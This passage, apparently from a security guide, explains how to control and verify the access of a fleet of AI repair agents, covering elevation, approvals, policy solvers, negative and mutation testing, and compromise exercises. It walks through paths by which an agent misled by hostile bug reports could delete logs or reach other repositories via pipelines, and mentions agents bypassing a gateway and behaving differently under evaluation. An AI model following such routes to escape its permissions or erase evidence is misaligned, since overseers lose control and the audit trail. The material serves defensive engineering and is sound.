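Most administrators need their powers only occasionally. With **time-limited elevation**, an engineer normally has no administrative rights, requests a specific one for a stated reason, and loses it automatically after, for example, 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Using IAM securely* recommends role grants that expire. If five administrators each need their rights for two hours a week, elevation cuts the total time their accounts hold those rights, and so the time a thief could use them, from 840 hours a week to 10.

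An attacker who controls an engineer's laptop can wait for an approved session or request one. They can also use a short session to create a permanent account, because accounts and permissions created during a session remain after it expires. The company should therefore review every identity, key and rule created during a session. Temporary elevation also delays urgent work and adds another service with administrative power, since the program that grants temporary rights can grant them to anyone.

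**Two-person approval** guards against an administrator who makes a mistake, acts maliciously or loses control of their account. The repair company might require it for changes to ceilings, trusted issuers and signing keys. The second person should approve the exact change. Neither person should be able to reset the other's password or create an account that counts as an approver, because one person could then supply both approvals.

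The main drawback of requiring another approver is delay. If the only other approver is reachable 80% of the time at night, one in five nighttime requests has to wait. With three possible approvers, each reachable 80% of the time and absent independently of the others, fewer than one in a hundred has to wait, but an attacker has more accounts to target. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

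### Access rules as reviewed code

A company can keep its access rules in a repository, review changes to them the way it reviews software changes, and have a program apply the approved version. This prevents changes that nobody sees or remembers. If someone adds a rule by hand, the program can report or remove it the next time it runs.

The rules should be in a repository separate from the 50 that the agents maintain, because anyone who can merge a change to the rules is an administrator. The program that applies the rules has even more power, since it can write any of them, so it needs its own protected machine and should read only the approved branch. Review slows small changes, and the program may undo an engineer's manual fix during an incident unless someone can pause it.

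Removing manual changes promptly matters because one forgotten path can be enough to let an attacker in. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company had isolated 98.7% of credentials across internal boundaries, and that such protections last only with continuous checks. The percentage does not show how much an attacker could reach with the remaining 1.3%.

### Emergency accounts

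These controls can lock out the people who need to fix them. A faulty rule might deny access to every administrator, or the identity provider might fail and disable the elevation service too. An **emergency account** works without the identity provider and has enough authority to restore normal access.

The repair company could keep two such accounts and store their hardware keys in separate safes. Any login should alert several people through a channel that the account cannot change. Staff should test the accounts every few months and replace their credentials after each use. This upkeep takes time. An account that bypasses the usual controls also remains a valuable target, even if nobody uses it for years.

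Members of the Kubernetes group system:masters bypass all access rules, and removing their role assignments does not change that. The Kubernetes guidance advises against adding users to the group. A company that uses the group for emergencies should issue a short-lived certificate and replace it regularly, because Kubernetes cannot revoke a single client certificate.

### An agent that manages other agents' access

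Suppose the teams send so many access requests that the company has an agent read each one and change the rules. Anyone who can submit a request can now try to mislead the agent, so the reach graph gains arrows from each of those people or programs to the agent, and from the agent to every identity whose permissions it can change.

Some platforms restrict the roles and permissions an agent can receive. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, agent identities cannot hold the Global Administrator or Group Administrator role, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). Microsoft says even administrators cannot consent to certain powerful permissions for an agent.

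A role meant only for managing agents can also give control over other accounts. Entra's Agent ID Administrator role let its holder become the owner of service principals (the accounts of programs), even those unrelated to agents, and then act with their permissions. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw on 9 April 2026, after the security company Silverfort reported it. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID’s New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused* reports that Silverfort had found at least one privileged service principal in 99% of the customer environments it reviewed. Microsoft's documentation listed the role as privileged, but the screen where administrators assign it did not label it that way.

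The repair company can let the access agent interpret requests while a fixed program grants access. The access agent submits only a repair agent's name, a repository and a duration. The program approves the request if the repository belongs to that repair agent's team and the duration is at most an hour, and sends everything else to a person. If hostile text completely misleads the access agent, each repair agent can reach its team's five repositories instead of one, which is the same as under team identities and fewer than all 50.

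The Five Eyes rule that agents must not change their own privileges would still let two access agents raise each other's privileges. The program should therefore refuse any change to an identity that can grant access.

### When the identity provider fails

The repair agents stop soon after the provider goes offline, but most repairs can wait. The log collector, the stop service and the on-call engineers need to keep working, which is a reason to give them a different issuer from the agents. Services should not start accepting expired tokens during an outage, because an attacker could then take the provider offline to keep using a stolen token.

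A compromised provider is worse because it may continue to work normally while it issues credentials to the attacker. Replacing the agents' tokens first would achieve nothing, since the attacker could immediately make more. The company has to replace each source of authority before the credentials that depend on it:

1. **Stop and preserve.** Suspend the agents, freeze changes to access rules and copy the logs to a place the provider's administrators cannot reach.
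2. **Regain control.** Use an emergency account from a clean machine to end all administrators' sessions and suspend their accounts. Rebuild the provider on new machines if the intruder's route is unknown.
3. **Replace the signing keys.** Create new ones on the clean system, make every service reject the old ones, and clear stored copies of keys and tokens.
4. **Check the rules.** Compare identities, permissions and trusted issuers with the last reviewed version, and remove anything the attacker added. Otherwise the attacker's account may receive a new credential in the next step.
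5. **Reissue from the top down.** Start with administrators, then the monitoring and deployment services, and finally the agents, on freshly installed images.
6. **Replace other secrets.** Change every database password, API key and cloud key that the attacker could have read, then restart the agents one team at a time. A secret that an agent needs in order to start has to change before the agent restarts.

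Microsoft's response in 2023 included several of these measures. Between 24 June and 3 July it revoked the stolen key, cleared related data from other systems, corrected the faulty check and replaced other signing keys. The group switched to phishing almost immediately after losing the key, which is good evidence that the revocation worked. The group might still have stolen other keys, so replacing the other signing keys was sensible.

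If one agent is compromised, the company can keep using the same signing key. It has to stop the agent, start a clean copy and replace any secrets the agent could read.

### Why revocation is incomplete

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. Suppose agent 047 receives a token at 10:00 that expires at 10:15, and the company revokes it at 10:04. The repository server will accept it for another 11 minutes. If the server fetches a list of revoked tokens every minute, it will accept the token for at most another minute, but the server then depends on that list.

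Other forms of access can last longer than the token:

| What remains | Why it still works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A login session opened with the token | The server may not check the token again for hours | Ending the session at the server |
| A token obtained by exchange | It has its own expiry time | Revoking it separately or waiting for it to expire |
| A stored copy of the old public key | The service still accepts tokens signed with the stolen key | Clearing the copy |
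| An account or key the attacker created | It does not depend on the original token | Finding and removing it |

Investigators need logs that link every token to the login it came from so they can find exchanged tokens. Microsoft's customers could not see these links in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers record them and show them to customers.

Deleting an account can have different effects on different systems. In Google Cloud, a new service account with a deleted account's name gets none of the old permissions, so Google advises disabling an account before deleting it, in case something still needs it. In Kubernetes, a new user with a deleted user's name can inherit all the rights still assigned to that name, so the company has to remove the old role assignments as well as the user.

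## Checking what the written access rules allow

When a new Kubernetes user inherits a deleted user's rights, the cluster follows its rules exactly but grants access that nobody chose to grant. The **intended permission** is the access someone meant to grant. The **written permission** is the access the rules grant if the service applies them correctly. The **enforced permission** is the access the running system grants. Suppose an administrator wants Team 3's agents to write to repositories 11 to 15 and enters the pattern "repository-1*". The asterisk matches any text, so the written permission also covers repositories 1, 10 and 16 to 19, for a total of eleven instead of the intended five. An analyst can find this kind of error from the rules alone, but has to test the live system to find a server that misapplies its rules.

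### How a service reaches a decision

Several people may have written the rules that apply to one request. AWS (2025) describes how its cloud combines them, roughly as follows:

1. The service refuses every request by default.
2. It looks for a rule that denies the request. One match is enough for a refusal, whatever the other rules allow.
3. It checks the limits on the whole organisation or account. These limits grant nothing, but the request must fall within them.
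4. It looks for a rule that allows the request, attached to either the identity or the resource. Within one account, one such rule is usually enough. Between accounts, both sides must allow the request.
5. It checks the identity's permission ceiling and any narrower limit on the current session.

A rule may also have conditions, such as a time or a network address, and it counts only when the request meets them. For a request q within one account, the usual result is:

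allowed(q) = (some allow rule matches q) ∧ (no deny rule matches q) ∧ (every limit permits q)

However, if a rule attached to a resource names one login session in the same account, AWS allows the action even if the ceiling leaves it out. An explicit denial still stops the action, and so does an organisation-wide limit that leaves it out.

### A wildcard that exposes the logs

Suppose the repair company has not yet moved its logs to a separate account. The agents keep temporary files in two stores, "repair-cache" and "repair-results", and the log store is called "repair-logs". Three rules apply:

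| Rule | Effect | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, for agent runtimes | Any file action in stores whose names begin with "repair-" | Agents create, replace and delete temporary files |
| Deny, for everyone | No deleting from "repair-logs" from outside the company's network | A thief with a stolen credential cannot erase evidence |
| Limit, for the whole account | Only the storage and code services | Nobody can start using other services |

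Each rule has a sensible purpose, and none mentions agents deleting logs. But if agent 047 follows a misleading bug report and tries to delete the file "repair-logs/november", the allow rule matches because the store's name begins with "repair-". The deny rule does not match because the agent runs inside the company's network. The limit permits storage requests, so the service deletes the file. The engineer may have written the wildcard before the log store existed.

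### Putting the question to a solver

A careful reader can find the fault among three rules, but not reliably among thousands. A program cannot try every request either, because there is no practical limit on the number of possible file names. It can instead use an SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories"). Given a formula about text, numbers and true-or-false values, a solver looks for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. The analysis has four steps:

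1. Translate the rules into a formula W that is true for exactly the requests they allow. Let p be the identity, a the action, r the file and n the network. The account limit permits all storage requests, so it drops out:

   W = (p is an agent ∧ r begins with "repair-") ∧ ¬(a = delete ∧ r begins with "repair-logs/" ∧ n = outside)

2. Write a second formula, F, for the requests that should be impossible:

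   F = (p is an agent ∧ a = delete ∧ r begins with "repair-logs/")

3. Have the solver look for a request that satisfies both W and F.
4. Read the answer. Here the solver might return p = agent-047, a = delete, r = repair-logs/november and n = inside, which is a concrete request that the rules wrongly allow.

The company then replaces the wildcard with the names of the two temporary stores. W now requires r to begin with "repair-cache/" or "repair-results/", and F requires it to begin with "repair-logs/". No file name can meet both conditions, so the solver reports that no such request exists. This proof covers every agent and every file name, including names nobody has used yet.

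The proof covers only the requests in F. Suppose the company had kept the wildcard and made the deny rule apply on every network. The solver would again find no forbidden request, because F includes only deletion requests, but an agent could still overwrite each log file with an empty one.

### Zelkova and combinations of rules

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues at AWS described this method in 2018, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Their tool, Zelkova, determines whether one policy (a set of rules) allows everything that another allows. A company can therefore write a policy that sets the most access it will permit, then check that the real policy allows nothing more.

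One example policy for a university course lets everyone read the course files, except that students may not read the exam answers. The exception blocks only students, so a stranger can read the answers. In another example, a policy is meant to make a message queue accept messages from only one source. Its condition is also true of a request that names no source, so anyone can send a message.

Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Most real policies are much easier. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS was already running it millions of times a day. But standard solvers failed on some small problems. Two solvers could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so the team built an extension for such patterns. *CloudSec* (2023), which describes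 a similar open-source tool, also reports sudden drops in solver speed. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or encounters a rule it cannot translate. A company that uses such a tool to approve changes should treat "unknown" as a failure.

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, which is not enough when access depends on several. Suppose the repair company moves its logs to a separate account, where a rule gives the whole agents' account full access to the log files so that the collector can write them. That rule does not name agent 047, and the agents' own rule, which still has the wildcard, cannot open another account's files by itself. Together, the two rules let agent 047 delete the logs, because the first gives the agents' account access and the second extends that access to the account's runtimes.

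*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show that analysing each policy separately and combining the answers gives wrong results. The resource's rule never matches the individual identity when checked alone, so requiring both policies to match would wrongly predict a refusal. The paper's tool checks the resource's rule twice, once for the individual identity and once for its account. It handles about two million requests a week inside AWS. On a million of them, the median time was 182 milliseconds and 99% took less than 349. One internal team uses the tool to check whether proposed organisation-wide limits would wrongly allow or block access.

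At that speed, the repair company could check every rule change before merging it. One question can cover a whole team, for example whether any Team 3 agent can write to a repository other than 11 to 15. Ten such questions would take about two seconds at the median speed.

Someone still has to write the questions. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes a service for AWS customers, IAM Access Analyzer, that instead reports what access the policies give, so that the customer can say which of it is intended. This would help a company that had not thought to ask about overwriting logs. AWS has since added checks for access that a customer specifies and for public access. Some companies build their own tools. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that Stedi, a software company, uses to show that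 its staff's identities cannot open customers' data. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have written much less about analysing access rules in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, than in AWS.

### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Zelkova had to support a policy language that AWS's customers were already using. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer language designed with analysis in mind. Like AWS's older language, Cedar refuses requests by default and lets a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule. It leaves out features that would make analysis unreliable, such as general loops.

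In return, its translation into formulas is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver proves no forbidden request exists, the rules allow none. Completeness means that the rules do allow every offending request the solver reports. Decidability means that a method exists that always reaches an answer, though not necessarily quickly. In tests on example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

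In 2025 AWS released the translator and a command-line tool as open source. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application with one long rule that lets owners view their own photos and lets anyone view image files that are not private. A developer splits this into two permit rules and a rule that forbids viewing private files. The tool reports that the new version allows less than the original, even though the two look equivalent, because owners can no longer view their own private photos. A few hand-written tests could easily miss this if none had an owner open a private photo.

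A company can use Cedar in its own applications or gateway, but the cloud provider will still apply its own rules to cloud resources. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025.

### Finding chains of identities

Even a correct answer about agent 047's own permissions can miss what it could do through other identities. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give the example of an administrator in department 2 who may manage any role whose name begins with "dept2/", except their own. A store of classified files admits only department 1. An attacker who controls the administrator's account can still read the files in five steps:

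1. Create a new role with a name that begins with "dept2/".
2. Give the new role full power over file stores.
3. Log in as the new role.
4. Delete the policy that restricts the classified store.
5. Read the files.

Shevrin and Margalit found such sequences with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. Their model represents each AWS action as a change to the state of the organisation. In accounts with hundreds of resources, the checker found attacks of up to five steps in under a minute. It can also prove that the model contains no attack, but it cannot find attacks that use techniques missing from the model.

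A graph search is simpler. Starting from one identity, the program follows every arrow to another identity, then every arrow from there, until it finds nothing new. In the repair fleet, it might find this chain:

| Arrow | What creates it | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 047 → test job | The agent can push a branch, and the pipeline runs the branch's own pipeline file | Repository team |
| Test job → test role | The cloud account accepts jobs from any branch | Cloud team |
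| Test role → installer's role | The test role may attach any role to a test machine | Test team |
| Installer's role → all 200 runtimes | The installer replaces the agents' software | Release team |

Agent 047's own rules cover one repository, but the search shows that it can reach 50. The other 199 agents can start the same chain, and all 200 paths depend on the cloud account's rule about branches. Restricting that rule to the main branch removes every path with one edit. The company should also restrict which roles the test role may attach, because anyone else who controls that role can still take over the installer.

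Four teams manage the four arrows, and each team's settings may look correct to that team. SpecterOps (2026), which sells the graph tool BloodHound Enterprise, warns that a GitHub setting that looks safe can combine with an AWS trust rule to allow unintended access. In July 2026 SpecterOps extended the tool to AWS and to Microsoft's identities for AI agents, so one graph can now cover a chain that crosses these systems.

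A graph search can also miss arrows. In Shevrin and Margalit's example, the attacker uses a role that does not exist when the search begins, so the tool has to treat the ability to create roles and grant them permissions as an arrow to everything those roles could do.

Access rules also don't show which text an agent reads, so a graph built only from them has no arrow from the author of a bug report to agent 047. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system whose graph records where data came from as well as which tools the agent can use. A solver then either approves a set of permissions or returns the path that breaks a rule. The guarantee covers only the graph, which may lack relevant facts that the system failed to extract from ordinary language.

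Information can also move between agents that both follow their rules. Suppose agent 047 may read repository 12 and write to a shared folder, and agent 150 may read that folder but not repository 12. Agent 047 can copy code from the repository to the folder, where agent 150 can read it. A check of agent 150's permissions would still correctly show no access to repository 12. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) reviews Zelkova and its successors and finds that they verify requirements on policies but not the flow of information through connected devices in the cloud.

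### The limit that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved

When identities can create other identities and pass on rights, checking the rules means working out whether any sequence of actions could give an identity a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this for every system in their general model.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that did not have it.

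The proof builds such a table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each program in the table represents one square of the tape and owns the next. Its rights over itself record the symbol on that square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's current state. Commands change the rights as the machine would change its tape, and create a new program when the machine needs another square. One particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether that happens, so none can determine for every protection system whether a given right leaks.

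Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrects two errors elsewhere in the Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman paper, but the undecidability result stands. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the problem remains undecidable even if nobody can remove a right.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular systems. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, a file's owner can let someone else read the file only if the owner can already read it. At the start nobody has the right to read anything, and no other command grants that right, so nobody can ever get it.

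Restrictions can also make the general question answerable. If no command can create anything, the table has a fixed size and a finite, though possibly enormous, number of states. With 200 agents, 50 repositories and separate rights to read and write, there are 20,000 yes-or-no entries and so 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question under this restriction is PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's problem. They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

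The later take-grant model lets rights move only in a few fixed ways, so an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right can spread, even if there is no limit on new objects. Zelkova avoids the difficulty by analysing only the current rules, not how someone might change them.

The repair company can impose a similar restriction on its fleet. If agents cannot grant permissions or create identities, even by acting through another identity, nothing they do changes the rules. A fixed program creates the task identities from 50 templates, one for each repository, so analysts can check 50 templates instead of 2,400 new identities a day. This does not cover administrators, who can change the rules and the templates.

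### What a proof assumes

A proof about access rules depends on an accurate model of the service that applies them. Barnett and colleagues used about 1,500 test cases to compare their model with the real AWS software and with a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. The model and the real software agreed every time. The program based on the documentation missed two unusual cases, so AWS changed the documentation. A company that had built its own analyser from the documentation could have made the same mistakes. Cedar's developers also use random tests to compare their software with a mathematical model. Cutler and colleagues report that these tests had found nearly two dozen bugs.

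The analysis also needs every relevant rule and accurate data about the identities and resources. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that if a Cedar rule causes an error during evaluation, the service ignores that rule. For example, a forbid rule might protect every store with the label "log". If the application does not supply the labels, the service ignores the failed rule, and a broad permit rule may let the agent delete the logs. Cedar can check rules in advance against a description of the application's data, but the check assumes that the data the application supplies will match that description. The application should therefore reject any request whose data do not match.

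Every request must also pass through the check. A proof about the rules of Kodathala's gateway would have been correct, but it would not have stopped the agents that used their built-in tools to bypass the gateway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent methods, lists the assumptions behind each method's guarantee. The repair company could list the assumptions behind its own proofs and name someone to check each one.

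### Permissions that agents have not used

Comparing the rules with the logs is another way to find excessive access. An unused-permission report lists the permissions an identity has but did not use during some period, such as 90 days. It requires no formula for forbidden requests, and it works well for a program that does the same job every day. If the log collector has not read a source file in 90 days, it probably never needs to.

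Agents' tasks vary much more. Suppose one repair in 5,000 needs permission to change a database's structure. A task identity exists for only one task, so the report has to group identities by template. Each repository has 48 tasks a day, or 4,320 in 90 days. The chance that none of them needs the permission is (1 − 1/5,000)⁴³²⁰, or about 42%. The report would list the permission as unused for about 21 of the 50 templates, although all 50 will eventually need it.

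Grouping the records by team reduces that chance to about 1%, but then one repair in repository 12 makes the permission look necessary in repositories 11 to 15. Using a longer period also catches more of the rare tasks, but it includes work the agents may no longer do.

Past use does not prove that an agent needs a permission either. Yang and colleagues found that some models chose powerful tools when ordinary ones would have worked. Past use can also include an attacker's actions.

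A report on access at a single moment can miss permissions that come and go. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) studied a large organisation's Azure accounts and found recurring patterns of permissions that a single snapshot does not reveal. If a release job receives access to the log store every Friday and loses it every Saturday, a check every Monday will never find that access.

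For agents, the report is best used as a list of permissions to review. The company can remove those that no expected task requires. If a permission is rarely needed but could do serious damage, such as changing a database's structure, agents can request it for a single task. If a repair unexpectedly needs that permission, the request delays only that repair, while leaving the permission in all 50 templates would make it available to any agent misled by hostile text.

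## Testing whether the running system refuses forbidden requests

A solver can prove that the written rules keep agent 047 out of repository 31. But the repository server may still let the agent in if the server is running last month's rules or if one of its functions skips the check. The company can find such faults only by sending requests to the running system. A **negative test** attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the system refuses it for the right reason.

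### Testing every cell of the access matrix

An access matrix has a row for each identity and a column for each action, and each cell records whether that identity may perform that action. A small matrix for the repair company might have four identities and 12 actions, three for each identity:

| Identity | Actions it may perform |
|---|---|
| Agent 047, working on repository 12 | Read repository 12; push a branch to it; add a record to the agents' log |
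| Analysis program | Read the agents' log; raise an alarm; ask the stop service to suspend an agent |
| Installer | Fetch an approved image; install it; restore the previous image |
| Administrative service | Create an identity; grant a permission; issue a task token |

No identity may perform another's actions, so the matrix has 4 × 12 = 48 cells, 12 allowed and 36 forbidden. Each cell takes four steps to test:

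1. Start a test program under the identity, in the place where that identity normally works, and let it get its credential from the usual issuer. A credential that an administrator makes by hand might carry different permissions.
2. Send the request in the same form as the identity that may make it.
3. Compare the reply with the expected one, including the reason for any refusal.
4. Check whether the resource has changed and whether the log contains the attempt.

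In agent 047's row, the test program takes the place of the model and sends the same request every time. If testers asked a real model to install an image and it declined, they would not learn whether the enforcement point would have blocked the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

If the enforcement is faulty, a forbidden test request will succeed, so the request should be harmless. Testers can try to write to a marker file in repository 31 instead of the working code there, as long as the same rule protects both.

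### Why the suite needs successes

If the network fails, all 36 forbidden requests fail too, so a suite made up only of negative tests passes. The 12 allowed requests expose this fault and also serve as controls for individual cells. Suppose agent 047 tries to install an image and the system refuses. The refusal is informative only if the agent's credential works for something else, such as reading repository 12, and the same installation request succeeds when the installer sends it. The first control rules out a broken credential, and the second rules out a mistake in the request that would make it fail for anyone.

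The successes also matter for their own sake. *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), a NIST guide, distinguishes privilege leakage, where someone gets access they should not have, from privilege blocking, where someone cannot get access they should have. The 36 negative tests check for leakage and the 12 positive ones for blocking. A company that tests only for leakage may tighten its rules until the agents cannot work, and engineers may then restore broad access in a hurry.

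### Why the reason for a refusal matters

Agent 047's request to write to repository 31 might fail because its token has expired, the tester misspelt the repository's name, or the server is rate-limiting the agent. None of these failures shows that the agent lacks permission. The tester should expect status code 403 with the error "insufficient_scope", and count a 401 as a failed test. Some services answer "not found" to hide that a resource exists, so the tester has to find the real reason in the service's log.

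*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches such a test. A user with read-only access directs an agent that may only search, and the agent tries to delete a record. The test passes if the system denies the request, names one of the expected causes, and records the user, the agent, the action and the decision.

A server can make a change and then return an error, so a test that reads only the reply would miss the change. *KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for business agents, avoids this problem by counting events at each stage, from the call at the gateway to the change at the target. In one of its 12 tests, 32 identical calls reached the gateway at the same time, and the target made only one change. In another, a tool's response contained a forged approval, but the system issued no authorisation and the target made no change. The target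 was a mock service, so these counts show that the checks worked in a laboratory setting.

A crash during a test also doesn't show that the system would refuse the request. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discards any run in which the software crashes, the versions differ from those registered, or the system fails to return to its starting state. The repair company could mark such results "unknown" and repeat the test.

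The full fleet needs a larger matrix. If testers try an identity from each of the 50 task templates against each of the 50 repositories, they make 2,500 write requests, of which 50 should succeed and 2,450 should fail. At ten requests a second, this takes just over four minutes.

### Properties that the matrix leaves out

The matrix covers only requests that a single agent makes with a valid token over an ordinary route. The next table lists properties that depend on other conditions, with a control for each.

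| Property to verify | Control that should succeed |
|---|---|
| A service refuses a token after it expires | The same request shortly before the expiry time |
| A service refuses a revoked token within the promised time, such as one minute | The same request before the revocation |
| The repository server refuses a token made for the log store | The log store accepts the token |
| A running agent loses a permission when an administrator withdraws it | The same request before the withdrawal |
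| An agent cannot change the cluster by a route that avoids the gateway | The same change through the gateway |
| A sub-agent cannot use repository C if its parent passed on only B | The sub-agent uses B |
| A runtime cannot change or delete log records | The runtime adds a record |
| A runtime cannot change the pipeline file | The runtime proposes a change in a permitted folder |
| A runtime cannot change permissions, including its own | The administrative service changes a test identity's permissions |

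The expiry test can use a one-minute token so that it does not hold up a release for 15 minutes. Services often accept a token for a short time after it expires, in case their clocks disagree, so the test has to wait until that period is over. The agent should keep running throughout the test of withdrawn permissions, because the fault the Five Eyes agencies describe is a program that relies on an old "allow" decision.

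The expected reason for a refusal also varies. If network rules block the direct route to the cluster, the test program gets no reply, so the tester has to look for the blocked connection in the network's log. The test matters because, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes, where access rules are enforced determines which operations a system can observe and which effects it can block.

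For sub-agents, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* gives an example with a planner that may search and write, and a worker that may also send email. When the worker tries to send an email on the planner's behalf, the system must either refuse or require a person's approval, and its log must show both agents. The worker must have its own permission to send email for the test to work, because otherwise the request would fail even in a system that ignored the planner's limits.

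### Covering combinations of conditions

Many rules depend on conditions such as the network, the time, the agent's model and the type of task. Hu and colleagues point out that fifty yes-or-no conditions have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible combinations, which is too many to test. Their method needs fewer tests because each way of getting access usually depends on only a few conditions. If none depends on more than three, the negative tests can cover every combination of values for any three conditions, except combinations that should give access.

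Their example has five conditions and two ways to get access, each of which depends on three of the conditions. Fourteen requests cover all 78 three-way combinations that do not by themselves give access, and the system should refuse all of them. The number of tests grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

The positive tests need one request for each way of getting access, and that request must not qualify in any other way. Suppose agent 047 may read a file either because the agent belongs to Team 3 or because the file is public. If testers check the Team 3 rule with a public file, the request will succeed even if that rule is broken. Together, the positive and negative tests detect any fault that involves up to three conditions, but they may miss faults that involve more.

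### Removing a rule to test the suite

A suite that always passes may be testing a sound system, or it may be unable to detect faults. **Mutation testing** distinguishes the two. Testers copy the system, introduce one fault into the copy's rules and run the suite against it. If no test fails, the suite cannot detect that fault.

Hu and colleagues list eight kinds of fault, including a missing rule, a missing condition, a condition that is always true and a reversed decision. They illustrate the method with a university where staff assign grades and students receive them. Under the three requirements, students cannot assign grades, staff can, and nobody can both assign and receive them. One faulty version of the rules stops staff from assigning grades, which breaks the second requirement. Another stops students from receiving grades, but all three requirements still hold, so they detect only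 one of the two faults. Adding a positive test, which requires that students can receive their grades, detects the other.

The repair company could apply the method to the rule that gives its pipeline cloud access, which requires repository 50, the main branch and the production environment. Testers remove the branch condition from the copy. If all the test jobs run on the main branch, the suite still passes, and the company learns that it has never tested an unreviewed branch. The new test should use an unreviewed branch with the correct repository and environment, since a wrong value in either would cause a refusal and hide the missing condition. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, a test that detects a missing condition in this kind of rule also detects a reversed one.

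Suppose the testers make 20 faulty copies and the suite detects 17. One of the other three behaves exactly like the original because a second rule blocks the same requests. No test could detect that change, so the testers leave it out of the score, which is 17/19, or 89%. The two undetected faults show which tests to add.

Each fault should make a particular test fail. If a faulty copy does not start, all 12 allowed requests fail, and the suite appears to have detected the fault without testing the rule. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* guards against this by pairing each fault with a minimal example and an expected reason for rejection. It also gives no credit for faults that only corrupt an outer hash, presumably because an integrity check would catch them regardless of the access rules.

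Overlapping controls need a variation on this method. Both the gateway and the Kubernetes API server are supposed to stop an agent from scaling a service to zero, so removing either rule may change nothing. Narasimha proposes "bypass testing", which disables the upper layers and checks that the next one prevents the harm on its own. Switching off the gateway's rule would probably expose the gap in the API server's rule, which does not cover the tool servers' accounts.

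The test copy needs its own signing keys and invented data, and it must not connect to live systems, because removing a rule during a test makes the copy vulnerable. It should otherwise match the live system as closely as possible. A test on a copy with different rules or software versions may miss a fault that exists only in production.

### At each change or on a schedule

Quick tests can block a faulty release, while slower ones have to run separately. A reasonable division for the repair company would be:

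| When | Tests |
|---|---|
| Before each change to rules, images, models, tools or the gateway takes effect | The 48 cells and the properties in the second table, on a copy |
| After the change, and at varying times every day | The same tests on the live system, with harmless targets |
| Every week | Faulty rules and disabled layers, on a copy |
| Every month | Each decoy credential and its alarm |
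| Twice a year, and after a major redesign | An exercise that starts with a compromised runtime |

The daily tests are necessary because access can change without a release. An engineer may edit a rule by hand, or a cloud provider may change how its service behaves. If such a change is equally likely at any moment, a monthly test leaves it undetected for 15 days on average, and a daily test for 12 hours. Varying the test time helps catch temporary access, such as the release job's access to the log store from Friday to Saturday.

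To test the 48 cells, the company must act as all four identities. A single test account that could do this would have the combined access of all four, so each test program should run under one identity and send its results to a collector that has no access to the other systems.

### Starting with a compromised runtime

The tests so far check requests that someone thought of in advance. In an **assumed-compromise exercise**, the company gives skilled testers control of one runtime and asks them to reach something that separation should protect. They might start with agent 047 during a task on repository 12 and try to reach repository 31, the log store, the pipeline or the identity provider.

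Testers can start with an agent that is already compromised. If they had to mislead it first, they might spend the whole exercise on that step, and if they failed, the company would learn something about the model but nothing about the boundaries around it. Starting after the compromise also matches Narasimha's threat model, which treats the agent as untrusted.

Before the exercise, the company agrees which systems are in scope, what the testers must not touch and who can stop them. Afterwards, it compares the testers' route with the reach graph. Suppose the testers get from agent 047 to a shared package store and from there to another team's runtime. If the graph has no arrow for one of those steps, the company's analysis missed that path. An exercise that finds no path is weaker evidence, because only a few people searched, and only for a few days.

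The exercise can also show how well the company detects and responds to an intruder. Useful measurements include the time from the first forbidden request to the first alarm, and from that alarm to the last request that any service accepts from the runtime. If tokens last 15 minutes and the issuer stops renewing them as soon as the alarm is raised, the second interval should be no more than 15 minutes unless login sessions remain open. The on-call engineers will probably respond faster than usual if they know the date of the exercise.

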